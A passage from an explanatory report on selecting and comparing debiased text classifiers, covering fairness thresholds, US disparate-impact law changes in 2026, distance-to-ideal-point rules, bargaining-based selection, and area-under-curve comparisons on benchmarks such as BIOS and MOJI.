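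Averages can also hide failures in individual runs, which matters because a firm deploys a single trained model. With a fairness floor of 63, ADV's test fairness averaged 67.3 over five runs with a standard deviation of 5.4, so at least one run may well have fallen below the floor.

### Thresholds in US employment and lending law

US law on disparate impact has a counterpart to each direction. A practice has a disparate impact when it applies the same rule to everyone but harms one group more than another.

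The four-fifths rule resembles a fairness floor. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. If a group's selection rate is below four fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. An employer whose test passes 60% of men would need to pass at least 48% of women. Because the rule uses a ratio, rates of 2% and 1% fail even though they are one point apart, while rates of 90% and 75% pass.

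The four-fifths rule is a looser form of demographic parity, so it reduces accuracy less. The bank with a perfect predictor has two equally large groups of applicants, in which 60% and 30% would repay. Under the four-fifths rule, it could approve 60% of the first group and 48% of the second, for an accuracy of 91%. Under full parity, its accuracy would be at most 85%.

The search for a less discriminatory alternative works in the other direction, starting from how well a practice serves the business and looking for another that does the job with less disparity. In employment, this is the last of three steps under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing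 that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative with less impact.

Federal agencies moved against disparate-impact liability in 2026. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion dated June 9, concludes that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. Its main argument is that they make employers liable for unequal effects regardless of intent, which pushes employers to make decisions by race. According to the Justice Department's summary, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose.

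Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the opinion does not have the force of law, so employers can still lose disparate-impact cases under Title VII. Claims under state law also survive, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The federal personnel office, OPM, has already removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has sent its plan to withdraw the guidelines to the White House for review. The National Law Review says the final rule was projected for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027, but there was no sign of it by early December. Withdrawal would leave the three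 steps in place because they are in the statute. The EEOC says it can issue binding regulations under Title VII only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting.

The change in lending went further. Under the old federal test, a lender could defend a practice with a disparate impact by showing that it met a legitimate business need. The defence failed if that need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less disparate means (Steptoe, *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed this test in a final rule, effective July 21, 2026, which states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability at all. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) adds that the bureau no longer uses disparate impact in supervising lenders or enforcing fair-lending law.

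KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) reports that, according to the bureau, the Fair Housing Act and state laws on disparate impact are unchanged. A mortgage lender may therefore still have to answer for a model with unequal effects. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that it is also unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

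### How much accuracy must a firm give up?

The Office of Legal Counsel holds that an employer must adopt an alternative only if it is equally effective, counting its cost and other burdens. If its cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the employer's judgment stands. The Office reasons that disparate impact matters only as evidence of intent. On this view, an employer who turns down an alternative with no drawbacks probably wanted the unequal result, but one who turns down a costlier or less effective alternative probably had ordinary business reasons.

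The office takes the phrase "equally effective" from *Wards Cove*, a Supreme Court decision of June 5, 1989, which drew on a plurality opinion from 1988. The phrase is not in the statute, and when Congress amended Title VII in 1991, it tied the meaning of "alternative employment practice" to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. The office also quotes a later Supreme Court formula, under which the alternative must be one that "serves the entity's legitimate needs". A slightly less accurate alternative could still meet that test.

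The office's position is even harder to defend on intent. In *Griggs*, the 1971 case that established disparate-impact liability, the Supreme Court ruled against the employer even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The office replies that the case involved at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination.

For classifiers, an equally effective alternative is close to one that dominates the firm's model, meaning it has less disparity and is no less accurate. Shen and colleagues' gender-only BIOS results show how this requirement affects which methods qualify, although they measure equal opportunity and legal disparity is usually measured by selection rates. BTEO would qualify because it was both fairer and more accurate than the standard model. ADV would not, because it was 5.6 points fairer but 0.6 points less accurate. FairBatch was 4.4 points fairer and only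 0.01 points less accurate, but the runs varied enough to hide a real loss of about a quarter of a point. An employer could therefore call FairBatch's effectiveness debatable and keep the standard model.

A strict standard spares judges from deciding how much accuracy a point of fairness is worth. It also limits the pressure on employers to meet quotas, which is the office's main concern. In its view, even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance. That would make it risky to choose a model for the purpose of narrowing a racial gap. Setting different thresholds for different groups raises further legal problems.

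The drawback of a strict rule is that no gain in fairness, however large, can justify even a small measurable loss of accuracy. The rule also gives firms a reason not to look for fairer models, since a firm that trains only one model never has to reject a fairer one. A rejected applicant who wants to prove that a fairer model exists would probably need the firm's data to build it.

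## What does choosing by distance to an ideal point assume?

Unlike a threshold, distance to the optimum (DTO) counts every point on both measures. If the ideal point has accuracy A and fairness F,

DTO = √((A − accuracy)² + (F − fairness)²)

and the model with the smallest distance wins. The rule needs no floor, but someone still has to decide where the ideal point lies, how to weight and scale the two measures, and what the measures are.

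Yu (1973), in *A Class of Solutions for Group Decision Problems*, proposed the idea for groups that must make one decision. Each coordinate of the "utopia point" is the best outcome one person could get. The group usually can't reach this point, so it takes the decision whose outcome is closest to it. Salukvadze's 1971 version dealt with control problems. In one of them, an object starts at rest and should reach a target as soon as possible and arrive at the highest possible speed. The distance adds a squared time to a squared speed, so measuring time in minutes instead of seconds can change the choice.

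Yu and Leitmann (1974), in *Compromise Solutions, Domination Structures, and Salukvadze's Solution*, point out that Salukvadze's rule belongs to the family Yu had described:

distance = (shortfall₁ᵖ + shortfall₂ᵖ)^(1/p)

Salukvadze's rule and DTO use p = 2. With p = 1, the distance is the sum of the shortfalls. As p grows, the larger shortfall counts for more, and at p = ∞ only the larger one counts.

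### Why the closest model is on the frontier

If model x dominates model y, neither of x's shortfalls is larger than y's and at least one is smaller. The sum of x's squared shortfalls is therefore smaller too, so y can't be the closest model. Han and colleagues call this a notable advantage of DTO in *Fair Enough*. But a closer model doesn't necessarily dominate a more distant one.

The proof works only if no candidate beats the ideal point on either measure. That condition can fail when researchers set the ideal accuracy to the standard model's and debiasing raises accuracy, as it does on MOJI. In the MOJI results from Shen and colleagues, ADV beats EO-CLA on both average accuracy (75.64% to 75.28%) and average fairness (89.33 to 89.23). But EO-CLA is closer to an ideal point with the standard model's accuracy of 72.30% and perfect fairness, at a distance of 11.175 to ADV's 11.180. This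 happens because the distance formula squares the accuracy gap, so accuracy above the ideal counts against a model just as accuracy below it does. The margin is tiny, but no sensible rule should choose a dominated model, so the ideal accuracy has to be at least as high as the best candidate's.

### How far away is the ideal point?

In *Fair Enough*, Han and colleagues use two ideal points for BIOS. In their plots, the ideal point is 82% accuracy and a fairness of 100, while in their results table it is 100 for both. They consider 82% sensible because the standard model's accuracy is the maximum for most debiasing methods, and they use 100 to keep comparisons consistent.

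Which method wins depends on how distance is measured. The table below shows four distances for each method, calculated from the test scores of the model that DTO selected on the four-group version of BIOS. The first column of distances comes from *Fair Enough*, and the other three are new calculations from its published averages.

| Method | Accuracy | Fairness | DTO from (100, 100) | DTO from (82, 100) | From (100, 100), squared accuracy shortfall counted twice | From (100, 100), gaps averaged over groups |
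|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 81.4 | 62.4 | 41.9 | 37.6 | **45.9** | **20.8** |
| ADV | 64.6 | 83.7 | 39.0 | **23.8** | 52.6 | 35.6 |
| DADV | 68.1 | 79.5 | 37.9 | 24.8 | 49.6 | 32.3 |
| A-ADV | 69.7 | 78.8 | **36.9** | 24.5 | 47.8 | 30.8 |

A-ADV is first when the ideal accuracy is 100% and ADV is first when it is 82%. To see why, let a be a model's accuracy shortfall from the nearer ideal point, c its fairness shortfall and r its distance, so that r² = a² + c². Moving the ideal point b points further along the accuracy axis changes the squared distance to

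(a + b)² + c² = r² + b² + 2ab

The b² term is the same for every model, but 2ab is larger for less accurate ones. With b at 18, ADV's 2ab is 626 because its accuracy is 17.4 points short of 82%, while A-ADV is 12.3 points short and its 2ab is 443. The difference of about 184 outweighs ADV's lead of 32 in squared distance from the nearer point. The two methods swap places when the ideal accuracy passes about 85.2%.

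ADV's lead of 0.7 points and A-ADV's lead of 2.1 are each less than one standard error, if accuracy and fairness vary independently. The five runs therefore don't show which method is closer to either ideal point. But papers rank methods by their averages, and that order changes with the ideal point. Moving the ideal point on the development set could also change which model is selected for each method.

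### The price hidden in a distance

Han and colleagues acknowledge that DTO assumes users have no preference between accuracy and fairness. But under DTO, how much accuracy a point of fairness is worth depends on the model's current shortfalls. For small changes, it is worth c / a points of accuracy, where c is the shortfall in fairness and a is the shortfall in accuracy. Measured from (100, 100), that is 2.0 points at INLP's position and 0.7 at A-ADV's. A user who thinks a point of fairness is worth the same amount of accuracy wherever a model starts should use a fixed weight instead of a distance.

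When the ideal point has the standard model's own accuracy, the rule can allow a very large loss of accuracy in exchange for a small gain in fairness. Raising that model's fairness from 58 to 59 reduces the squared distance from (82, 100) by 42² − 41² = 83. Accuracy could therefore fall by up to 9.1 points without increasing the distance, since 9.1² is about 83. With an ideal point of (100, 100), it could fall by only 2.2 points.

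Few users would give up nine points of accuracy for one of fairness, which is a good reason not to put the ideal point at the standard model's accuracy. Putting it at 100% also has a weakness, because perfect accuracy may be impossible on a task with ambiguous inputs or wrong labels. The distance then includes a shortfall that no method could remove, and because of that shortfall, further losses of accuracy add more to the distance.

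### Weights and units

A user who cares more about accuracy can give it more weight. Counting the squared accuracy shortfall twice moves INLP from last place to first. With (100, 100) as the ideal point, A-ADV ranks first only if the weight on accuracy is between about 0.55 and 1.69 times the weight on fairness. INLP ranks first above that range and ADV below it. DADV never ranks first at any weight.

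Changing the units of a measure has the same effect as changing its weight, a "defect" of compromise solutions that Yu and Leitmann warn users about. Accuracy and fairness both nominally run from 0 to 100, but the size of a fairness point depends on how researchers combine the gaps. Averaging the gaps over the four groups instead of summing them makes every fairness shortfall a quarter as large. This keeps the models in the same order by fairness but puts INLP first on DTO by about ten points, as the last column of the table shows. Two papers could therefore report different winners from the same predictions, true positive rates and ideal point.

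Choosing by distance also requires choosing the exponent p. With p = 1, moving the ideal accuracy from 82% to 100% adds 18 to every model's distance, so it can't change the order, and A-ADV leads ADV by 0.2 points in both cases. But p = 1 simply adds accuracy and fairness, so one point of either is worth the same at every level. With p = ∞, the distance is the larger of the two shortfalls, and the ideal point affects the order again. A-ADV wins from (100, 100) with a distance of 30.3 points, but is third from (82, 100), where ADV wins with 17.4.

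Yu and Leitmann also object that a distance requires more information about preferences than most people have. From a given model, dominance rules out only changes that make at least one measure worse and neither better. With two measures, that is a quarter of the possible directions of change. A distance rules out half of them, which requires knowing, at every point, the exact rate at which to trade one measure for the other. Someone may know only that this rate lies within certain bounds, and Yu and Leitmann suggest using those bounds directly.

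Suppose a user of the BIOS models thinks a point of fairness is worth between one and three points of accuracy. INLP drops out because A-ADV beats it whenever a point of fairness is worth more than 0.71 points of accuracy, and DADV drops out because ADV beats it above 0.83. ADV also beats A-ADV above 1.04, which covers nearly all of the user's range, so the choice is nearly settled without an ideal point.

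### When the candidates set the ideal point

The original version of DTO, which Han and colleagues introduced in *Balancing out Bias*, takes its ideal point and scale from the models being compared. It divides each model's accuracy by the highest accuracy and its fairness by the highest fairness, then measures the distance from the scaled scores to (1, 1). On MOJI, for example, the best accuracy was 74.9 and the best fairness was 92.9. DADV's accuracy of 74.5 and fairness of 81.5 scaled to 0.995 and 0.877, which gave a distance of 0.123.

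With this version, adding a poor model can change which of two better models wins. Take three invented models:

| Model | Accuracy | Fairness | DTO with X and Y only | DTO with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.167 | **0.212** |
| Y | 0.70 | 0.72 | **0.125** | 0.239 |
| Z | 0.92 | 0.20 | – | 0.722 |

Y beats X when they are the only candidates. Adding Z raises the best accuracy from 0.80 to 0.92, although Z is so unfair that it comes last by a wide margin. Both X and Y are now further from the best accuracy, and Y's distance to the ideal point grows more because Y was already less accurate than X.

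The same thing can happen with the published BIOS scores. *Balancing out Bias* compares several ways of reweighting the training data. One gives men and women equal total weight (82.3% accuracy, a gap of 15.6 points), and another gives equal weight to every combination of gender and profession (74.7%, 7.4 points). In a small table with four models, the first method has the lower DTO, 0.089 against 0.092. A larger table in the same paper includes a model with a gap of 5.6 points and another with an accuracy of 82.4%. Measured against those best values, the second method has the lower DTO, 0.095 against about 0.106. (The 0.106 was calculated for this report, because the larger table leaves out the first method.) The standard model's DTO also rises from 0.093 to 0.110 between the two tables, although its accuracy and gap are the same in both. DTO scores from different tables are therefore comparable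 only if the ideal point and the scaling are the same.

Later work still takes the ideal point from the candidates. In *Balancing the Scales*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2024) tested reinforcement learning, which trains a classifier through rewards, as a way of debiasing. They compared nine methods on the gender-only version of BIOS and set the ideal point at the highest accuracy (81.1%) and smallest gap (7.1 points) among them. An ordinary classifier trained on reweighted examples had the lowest DTO at 1.0, compared with 1.4 for DADV. They describe the reweighted classifier's performance as state of the art.

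DADV is slightly closer than the reweighted classifier to an ideal point of 100% accuracy and zero gap, at a distance of 21.0 compared with 21.1. These distances are practically tied, but DADV is 0.7 points more accurate and the reweighted classifier's gap is 1.4 points smaller, and each difference is at least four standard errors. Because each method is clearly better on one measure, the ranking depends on the ideal point.

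Models with similar distances can also differ widely in accuracy and fairness. On the tweets, two of the reinforcement-learning methods had DTO scores of 4.4 and 4.8. The first had an accuracy of 75.4% and a gap of 14.4 points, while the second had an accuracy of 70.8% and a gap of 10.0 points. Eshuijs and colleagues also used DTO to decide which stage of training to keep, and they accept that choosing another stage might have reversed which of the two methods was fairer and which was more accurate.

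### Can axioms justify the straight line?

Yu and Leitmann list independence of irrelevant alternatives among the properties of compromise solutions. Under this property, removing options nobody would choose doesn't change the choice. But they state it on the condition that the ideal point stays where it is, and removing Z from the example moves that point.

This problem disappears when the ideal point is fixed in advance, and the case for straight-line distance then looks strong. Rubinstein and Zhou (1999), in *Choice problems with a 'reference' point*, prove that choosing the option closest to the reference point is the only rule that satisfies both independence of irrelevant alternatives and a symmetry condition. The symmetry condition says that if the set of options is symmetric about a line through the reference point, the choice must lie on that line.

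One of their examples is a building project that has to move from its agreed location. Treating all directions alike is reasonable there, because a metre north and a metre east are the same length. It is much less reasonable for accuracy and fairness, because a slanted line on the plot trades one for the other at a particular rate, and the line's slope changes with the units used to measure them.

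In *An Axiomatization of the Euclidean Compromise Solution*, Voorneveld and van den Nouweland consider the case where the ideal point moves with the options. They prove that straight-line distance is the only rule that satisfies six axioms. Many other compromise rules satisfy five of them but not the sixth, which they call scaling and which specifies how a change of units must affect the choice.

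Suppose, as an invented example, that gaining a point of fairness always means losing a point of accuracy, and that the option closest to the ideal is 10 points short on each. If accuracy is instead measured in half-points, every accuracy number doubles, and the closest option is now 8 half-points short on accuracy and 16 points short on fairness. In the original units, the choice has moved from 10 points short on each to 4 short on accuracy and 16 short on fairness, though only the unit changed. It is hard to see why a user would want this, so the theorem describes DTO accurately but gives little reason to adopt it.

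Both theorems also assume a convex set of options, which means that every point on a straight line between two options is also an option. A list of trained models isn't convex, but developers could fill the gaps by randomly choosing which of two models to use for each person. Accuracy and the true positive rates would then be averages of the two models' values, and fairness would be at least as high as the average of their fairness scores. But two people with identical biographies could get different answers by chance.

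### One axis per group

Yu's original rule had one axis for each person. The closest equivalent for classifiers has one axis for each demographic group, and MEDFAIR used DTO this way. The BIOS comparisons instead have one axis for accuracy and one for fairness. The choice of axes can also reverse a ranking.

In an invented example, two models are tested on two groups of equal size. Model P is right for 90% of group A and 70% of group B, while model Q is right for 78% of group A and 76% of group B.

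| Model | Overall accuracy | Gap | Distance on accuracy and fairness | Distance with one axis per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 20 | 28.3 | **31.6** |
| Q | 77 | 2 | **23.1** | 32.6 |

The reason is again a hidden weight. If m is the average error of the two groups and d is the gap between them, the squared distance on the accuracy and fairness axes is m² + d². With one axis per group, the squared distance is the sum of the two squared errors, which equals

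2m² + d²/2

The gap therefore has only a quarter as much weight relative to accuracy as it had before.

The two versions also treat levelling down differently. Suppose model P's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% for group A and stays at 70% for group B. Its overall accuracy falls to 75% and its gap to 10 points, so its distance from the ideal point on the accuracy and fairness axes falls from 28.3 to 26.9. With one axis per group, the distance rises from 31.6 to 36.1. On group axes, making a group worse off without helping anyone can never bring a model closer to the ideal point. This is a strong argument for using group axes in diagnosis, but less so for scarce resources, where Zong and colleagues consider the gap more relevant.

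### Selection as a bargain between groups

Once each group has its own axis, choosing a model resembles a negotiation, because each group would like the model that serves it best but all must share one. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) analyze this choice in *Maximin Relative Improvement* using bargaining theory, the branch of economics that studies how parties should divide the gains from an agreement.

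They treat the groups as the players. A group's utility is minus its risk, where risk is the model's average loss on that group. If the groups fail to agree, every group gets a simple baseline predictor, such as one that always predicts the average. The ideal point consists of the risk each group would have under the model that suits it best. The options are all the combinations of group risks that the available models can produce.

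In these terms, several existing methods for training a model are classical bargaining solutions, and they can serve equally well as rules for choosing among trained models.

| Rule | What it optimizes | Bargaining solution | Can rescaling one group's risk change the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | Lowest risk for the worst-off group | Rawlsian | Yes |
| Maximin explained variance | Largest minimum gain over the baseline | Egalitarian | Yes |
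| Minimax regret | Smallest maximum shortfall from a group's own best | Equal loss | Yes |
| Nash | Largest product of the groups' gains | Nash | No |
| Relative improvement | Largest minimum share of the possible gain | Kalai–Smorodinsky | No |

Minimax regret is Yu's distance with p = ∞ and one axis per group, so it is a close relative of DTO. The last rule is the one that Han, Banerjee and Sun propose. For each group, they calculate

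relative improvement = (baseline risk − model's risk) / (baseline risk − group's best possible risk)

A value of 100% means the model serves the group as well as any available model could. A value of 0% means it does no better than the baseline, and a negative value means it does worse. The rule picks the model whose lowest value across the groups is highest.

### Predicting income in North Dakota

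In their main example, a model predicts the income of full-time workers in North Dakota from age alone, using US census survey data from 2018. Age is about ten times as useful for predicting the incomes of non-white workers as for white workers. Minimax regret gives a relative improvement of −74% for white workers and 82% for non-white workers, so white workers would be better off with the baseline. The proposed rule gives both groups a relative improvement of 57%.

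Suppose that, measured in units of risk, white workers can gain at most 1 unit over the baseline and non-white workers at most 10. Under minimax regret, white workers lose 0.74 units and end up 1.74 short of their best, while non-white workers gain 8.2 and end up 1.8 short. The two shortfalls are nearly equal, as the rule is designed to make them, but white workers could gain only 1 unit, so a shortfall of that size leaves them worse off than the baseline. Under the proposed rule, white workers gain 0.57 units and non-white workers gain 5.7.

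Compared with minimax regret, the proposed rule therefore lowers white workers' risk by 1.3 units and raises non-white workers' risk by 2.5. If the groups count equally, minimax regret gives the lower total risk. If each worker counts equally, the proposed rule gives the lower total once white workers outnumber non-white workers by about two to one, as they do in North Dakota.

Some difference between two groups' possible gains is common, although a model that uses only age is artificial and Han, Banerjee and Sun chose a state where the difference is unusually large. They examined 400 combinations of state, single feature and grouping by race or sex. The ratio between the two groups' possible gains ranged from 0.04 to 3.48. In 26% of the combinations, one group had more than twice as much to gain as the other, and only 27% had ratios close to one.

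### What can axioms settle?

For two groups, relative improvement is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Pareto optimality: the chosen model is on the frontier of the two groups' risks.
- Symmetry: swapping the groups' labels only swaps their results.
- Scale invariance: changing the units of one group's risk doesn't affect the choice.
- Individual monotonicity: if more models become available and the other group's best possible result stays the same, a group doesn't end up worse off.

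Among the other rules, the Nash solution can violate the monotonicity axiom. GroupDRO, maximin explained variance and minimax regret lack scale invariance and guarantee only a weaker form of Pareto optimality, which excludes a model only if another is better for every group. Roth proved in 1979 that no rule satisfies all four axioms when there are more than two groups, so Han, Banerjee and Sun modify the last axiom and break ties by comparing the second-worst group, then the third-worst, and so on.

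These results are useful because they show what each rule commits its users to. For example, someone who insists on scale invariance can't consistently use minimax regret. But the results don't establish which axioms a user should insist on. Han, Banerjee and Sun accept this and offer the axioms as a guide. Users decide which axioms fit their setting, and that choice determines the rule. Someone who wants every group to benefit, or at least not lose, whenever more models become available would choose the egalitarian rule over Han, Banerjee and Sun's.

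Scale invariance is the axiom most open to dispute. It makes sense when scores have units that aren't comparable, as with accuracy and fairness, but less sense when the units are comparable. For example, a missed cancer is equally serious in any group, yet under a rule based only on percentages of the possible gain, preventing 1 of 2 avoidable misses in one group counts the same as preventing 50 of 100 in another.

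The monotonicity axiom is also weaker than it sounds. Suppose four invented models give two groups gains over the baseline of (6, 6), (5, 9), (10, 0) and (0, 10). The best possible gain is 10 for each group, so relative improvement picks (6, 6), which gives both groups 60% of their best. Now add a fifth model with gains of (0, 20). The rule would never pick this model, but its presence raises the second group's best possible gain to 20. The first model now gives that group only 30%, so the rule switches to (5, 9), and the first group's gain falls by one point. The axiom allows this because the second group's best possible gain has changed. Z caused the same problem for DTO.

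The axioms don't specify the baseline either. If the baseline is among the available models, the chosen model can't give any group a relative improvement below zero, because the baseline gives every group exactly zero. Han, Banerjee and Sun call this a no-harm guarantee. But they advise against using a model trained on all groups together as the baseline, since it is already a compromise between them. The guarantee is therefore relative to something like guessing the average, and a group could still do worse than under the standard model.

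Axioms cannot make up for a lack of data either. The possible error in estimating relative improvement shrinks with the square root of the smallest group's size, but grows in inverse proportion to the smallest possible gain. For a group with almost nothing to gain, like white workers in the North Dakota example, a small error in the measured risk can greatly change the estimated relative improvement.

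Han, Banerjee and Sun note that their rule also works with competing measures in place of groups, so it can be applied to the accuracy and fairness of the four BIOS models. The rule needs a starting level and a best level for each measure. Here, fairness runs from 58 to 100, and accuracy runs from 29.9%, the score for calling everyone a professor, to 82%. ADV wins because it achieves at least 61% of the possible gain on both measures, compared with 51% for DADV, 50% for A-ADV and 10% for INLP. If the user instead starts from 50% accuracy, because anything lower would be useless, ADV drops to 46% and DADV wins with 51%. The rule avoids the problem of units, but its winner here depends on the starting level.

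## Can methods be compared without picking one model from each?

Thresholds and distances both reduce each method to a single model before the comparison. In *Fair Enough*, Han and colleagues instead propose measuring the area under each method's whole trade-off curve, with accuracy on the horizontal axis. They call this score the area under the performance-fairness curve (AUC-PFC), and a larger area is better.

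On the four-group version of BIOS, DADV has the largest area (44.5), followed by A-ADV (44.0), ADV (43.6) and INLP (39.8). However, A-ADV ranked first under three of the seven selection rules and DADV under only two. Han and colleagues conclude that DADV is slightly better overall on this dataset.

The area is closely related to DTO. If a line from the ideal point sweeps across the curve, its length at each angle θ is the DTO of the point it touches, and

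area between curve and ideal point = ½ ∫ DTO(θ)² dθ

(The formula in their appendix omits the half and the square, so it would not give an area.) Still, the area avoids two of DTO's problems. Raising the ideal accuracy from 82% to 100% changed the winner on DTO, but it adds the same amount to every method's area, provided the curves share their endpoints. Averaging the gaps over groups instead of summing them put INLP first on DTO, but it shrinks the area above every curve by the same factor, which does not change the ranking.

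### Where the area comes from

If we join each method's published test results with straight lines and extend every curve to the fully fair model with 29.8% accuracy, we get almost exactly the published areas. This suggests that the published areas cover accuracies from about 30% to 82%. We can use the same lines to calculate how much of each area lies above 70% accuracy.

| Method | Published area | Area from joined points | Part above 70% accuracy |
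|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 39.8 | 40.0 | 7.4 |
| ADV | 43.6 | 43.7 | 7.5 |
| A-ADV | 44.0 | 44.0 | 7.4 |
| DADV | 44.5 | 44.6 | 7.7 |

INLP trails DADV by 4.7 points overall but by only about 0.2 above 70% accuracy, so nearly all of its deficit comes from models that few people would use. About two thirds of DADV's area lies below 61.8% accuracy, the level of its fairest published model, and DADV has no published models in that range. The straight line across it shows what anyone could get by taking DADV's fairest model and randomly replacing its answers with "professor".

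DADV's lead over A-ADV is also small. A difference of 0.5 in area, averaged over 52 points of accuracy, is about one point of fairness. By comparison, the fairness of a single setting near 70% accuracy had a standard deviation of about seven points across runs. Han and colleagues give no standard deviation for the areas.

### A preference inside the area

An invented example shows how models nobody would deploy can determine the result. Method X has three models, with (accuracy, fairness) of (0.80, 0.60), (0.70, 0.80) and (0.50, 0.95). Method Y has two, at (0.80, 0.70) and (0.60, 0.85). For each method, we plot a staircase showing, at each level of accuracy, the fairness of the fairest model that is at least that accurate. The area under the staircase is 0.695 for X and 0.650 for Y.

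| Accuracy required | Fairness of X | Fairness of Y | X's lead in area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.85 | +0.050 |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 | −0.005 |
| 0.60 to 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | +0.010 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.010 |

X's whole lead comes from the first row. If the task is a yes-or-no question with equally common answers, a coin toss would meet any accuracy requirement in that row. Counting only accuracy above 0.50, Y leads 0.225 to 0.220. Above 0.60 the methods tie, and above 0.70 Y leads 0.070 to 0.060.

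Han and colleagues offer a partial AUC-PFC for this reason. It counts only the part of the curve that meets a minimum accuracy, a minimum fairness or a maximum DTO. One of their examples requires accuracy above 49%. This is a sensible correction, but someone has to choose the limit, and in the example that choice determines which method ranks first.

Comparing methods by the full area also implies a preference. The area divided by the width of the accuracy range is the average fairness a method would provide to users whose accuracy requirements were spread evenly over that range. Few real groups of users have requirements spread that way. A hospital that needs 80% accuracy, for example, gains nothing from a method's excellent results at 40%.

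### Averaging over every setting

Jones, Hickey and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms*, use a different single number, which they call fair efficiency. Many classifiers give each person a score between 0 and 1 and approve those above a decision threshold. Jones and colleagues, who work at the credit-data company Experian, wanted to compare methods without fixing either that threshold or the trade-off setting. They average performance over all thresholds and all settings, each scaled from 0 to 1, and do the same for fairness. If the two averages are P and F,

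fair efficiency = 2PF / (P + F)

This is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either average is low. Averages of 0.6 and 0.6 give 0.6, while averages of 1.0 and 0.2 give 0.33, although the ordinary mean is 0.6 in both cases.

Fair efficiency averages over a method's settings, so a bad setting lowers the score even if no user would choose it. The area under a frontier avoids this problem because the frontier leaves that model out. Fair efficiency also depends on how the developers number the settings. Reweighting, for example, is either on or off, and Jones and colleagues treat every setting below 0.5 as off, so half of its score comes from a model with no debiasing. If they had switched it on at 0.1, the score would generally change even though the two available models would be the same.

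### What no set of scores can establish

The stepwise area in the example has a longer history in multi-objective optimization, the study of problems with several competing goals. Researchers in that field call it the hypervolume, because it becomes a volume with three or more measures, and use it to compare search algorithms that each return a set of compromises. AUC-PFC is nearly the same measure, but with sloping lines instead of steps.

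Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues (2003), in *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers*, examined what we can conclude from such scores. They count frontier A as better than frontier B if the two differ and, for every point on B, A has a point at least as good on every measure. A better frontier always has a larger hypervolume, but a frontier with a larger hypervolume isn't always better. X has a larger area than Y, yet no model on X is at least as good as Y's model at (0.80, 0.70) on both measures. If A has the larger hypervolume, we can conclude only that B is not better than A. A may be better, or neither may be.

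Adding more scores doesn't solve this. Suppose researchers calculate any finite number of scores from each frontier separately, such as its area, spread and distance from some ideal, and then compare the two lists by any rule. Zitzler and colleagues prove that, with two or more measures, no such procedure can correctly determine for every pair of frontiers whether one is better than the other.

The proof uses a line on which improving one measure always worsens the other. No point on the line dominates another, so any collection of its points is a possible frontier. Take two different collections and a point p that belongs to only one of them. If the collection containing p has other points, it is better than p alone. The other collection isn't, because none of its points is at least as good as p on both measures. A procedure that works only from scores would treat the two collections alike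 when comparing each with p if their scores were the same, so it must give them different scores. (A similar argument covers collections with one point.) But there are more collections of points on a line than there are lists of real numbers of any given finite length, so some collections must share the same scores.

Real experiments train a limited number of models, which makes it possible in principle to compare frontiers using a single score. If no frontier has more than a fixed number of points, one can interleave the digits of all its coordinates to form one number, then recover the coordinates when comparing frontiers. Zitzler and colleagues point out that this is of little practical use, since the number doesn't show how much better one frontier is. They also prove that if dominance is to be judged simply by which scores are higher, even comparing single models requires at least as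 many scores as there are measures, so at least two for accuracy and fairness.

AUC-PFC can still be useful, but the theorem means that a larger area doesn't prove one method is better for every user. Han and colleagues' cautious wording about DADV is compatible with that.

### Comparing frontiers in pairs

The limit applies only to scores calculated from one frontier at a time. Zitzler and colleagues recommend a measure calculated from two frontiers together. One version is the smallest amount that must be added to both scores of every X model so that, for each Y model, some X model is at least as good on both scores. If the amount is zero or less, X already meets this condition. Calculating the amount in both directions shows whether one frontier is better and gives some idea of how far apart they are.

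For the invented methods, the amount is 0.10 in each direction, so neither frontier covers the other and both fall short equally, even though X had the larger area. For the published BIOS models with more than 65% accuracy, DADV would need 1.8 more points on both measures to cover A-ADV, and A-ADV would need about 3.6 more to cover DADV. This agrees with the earlier finding that the curves cross.

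Comparing frontiers means reporting more numbers, because four methods need 12 comparisons instead of four scores. The amounts also weight a point of accuracy and a point of fairness equally, as DTO does, but whether one frontier covers another doesn't depend on units.

A user deploying a classifier still needs a single model. The search in *FairRF* returns a whole frontier, and stakeholders choose a model from it according to their priorities.

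### Comparing each method with random overwriting

*Fairea* (Hort, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark for the easier question of whether a debiasing method beats a trade-off that requires no skill. The benchmark replaces a random 10% of the standard model's predictions with the most common class, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, like the random replacement applied to BIOS earlier. Joining the resulting points gives a baseline.

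Suppose a standard model is 85% accurate with a gap of 20 points in approval rates, and always predicting the most common class is 75% accurate. Overwriting 60% of the predictions leaves a gap of 8 points and an accuracy of 79%. Fairea sorts the possible outcomes for a debiasing method into five categories:

| Category | Accuracy | Gap | Example (accuracy, gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
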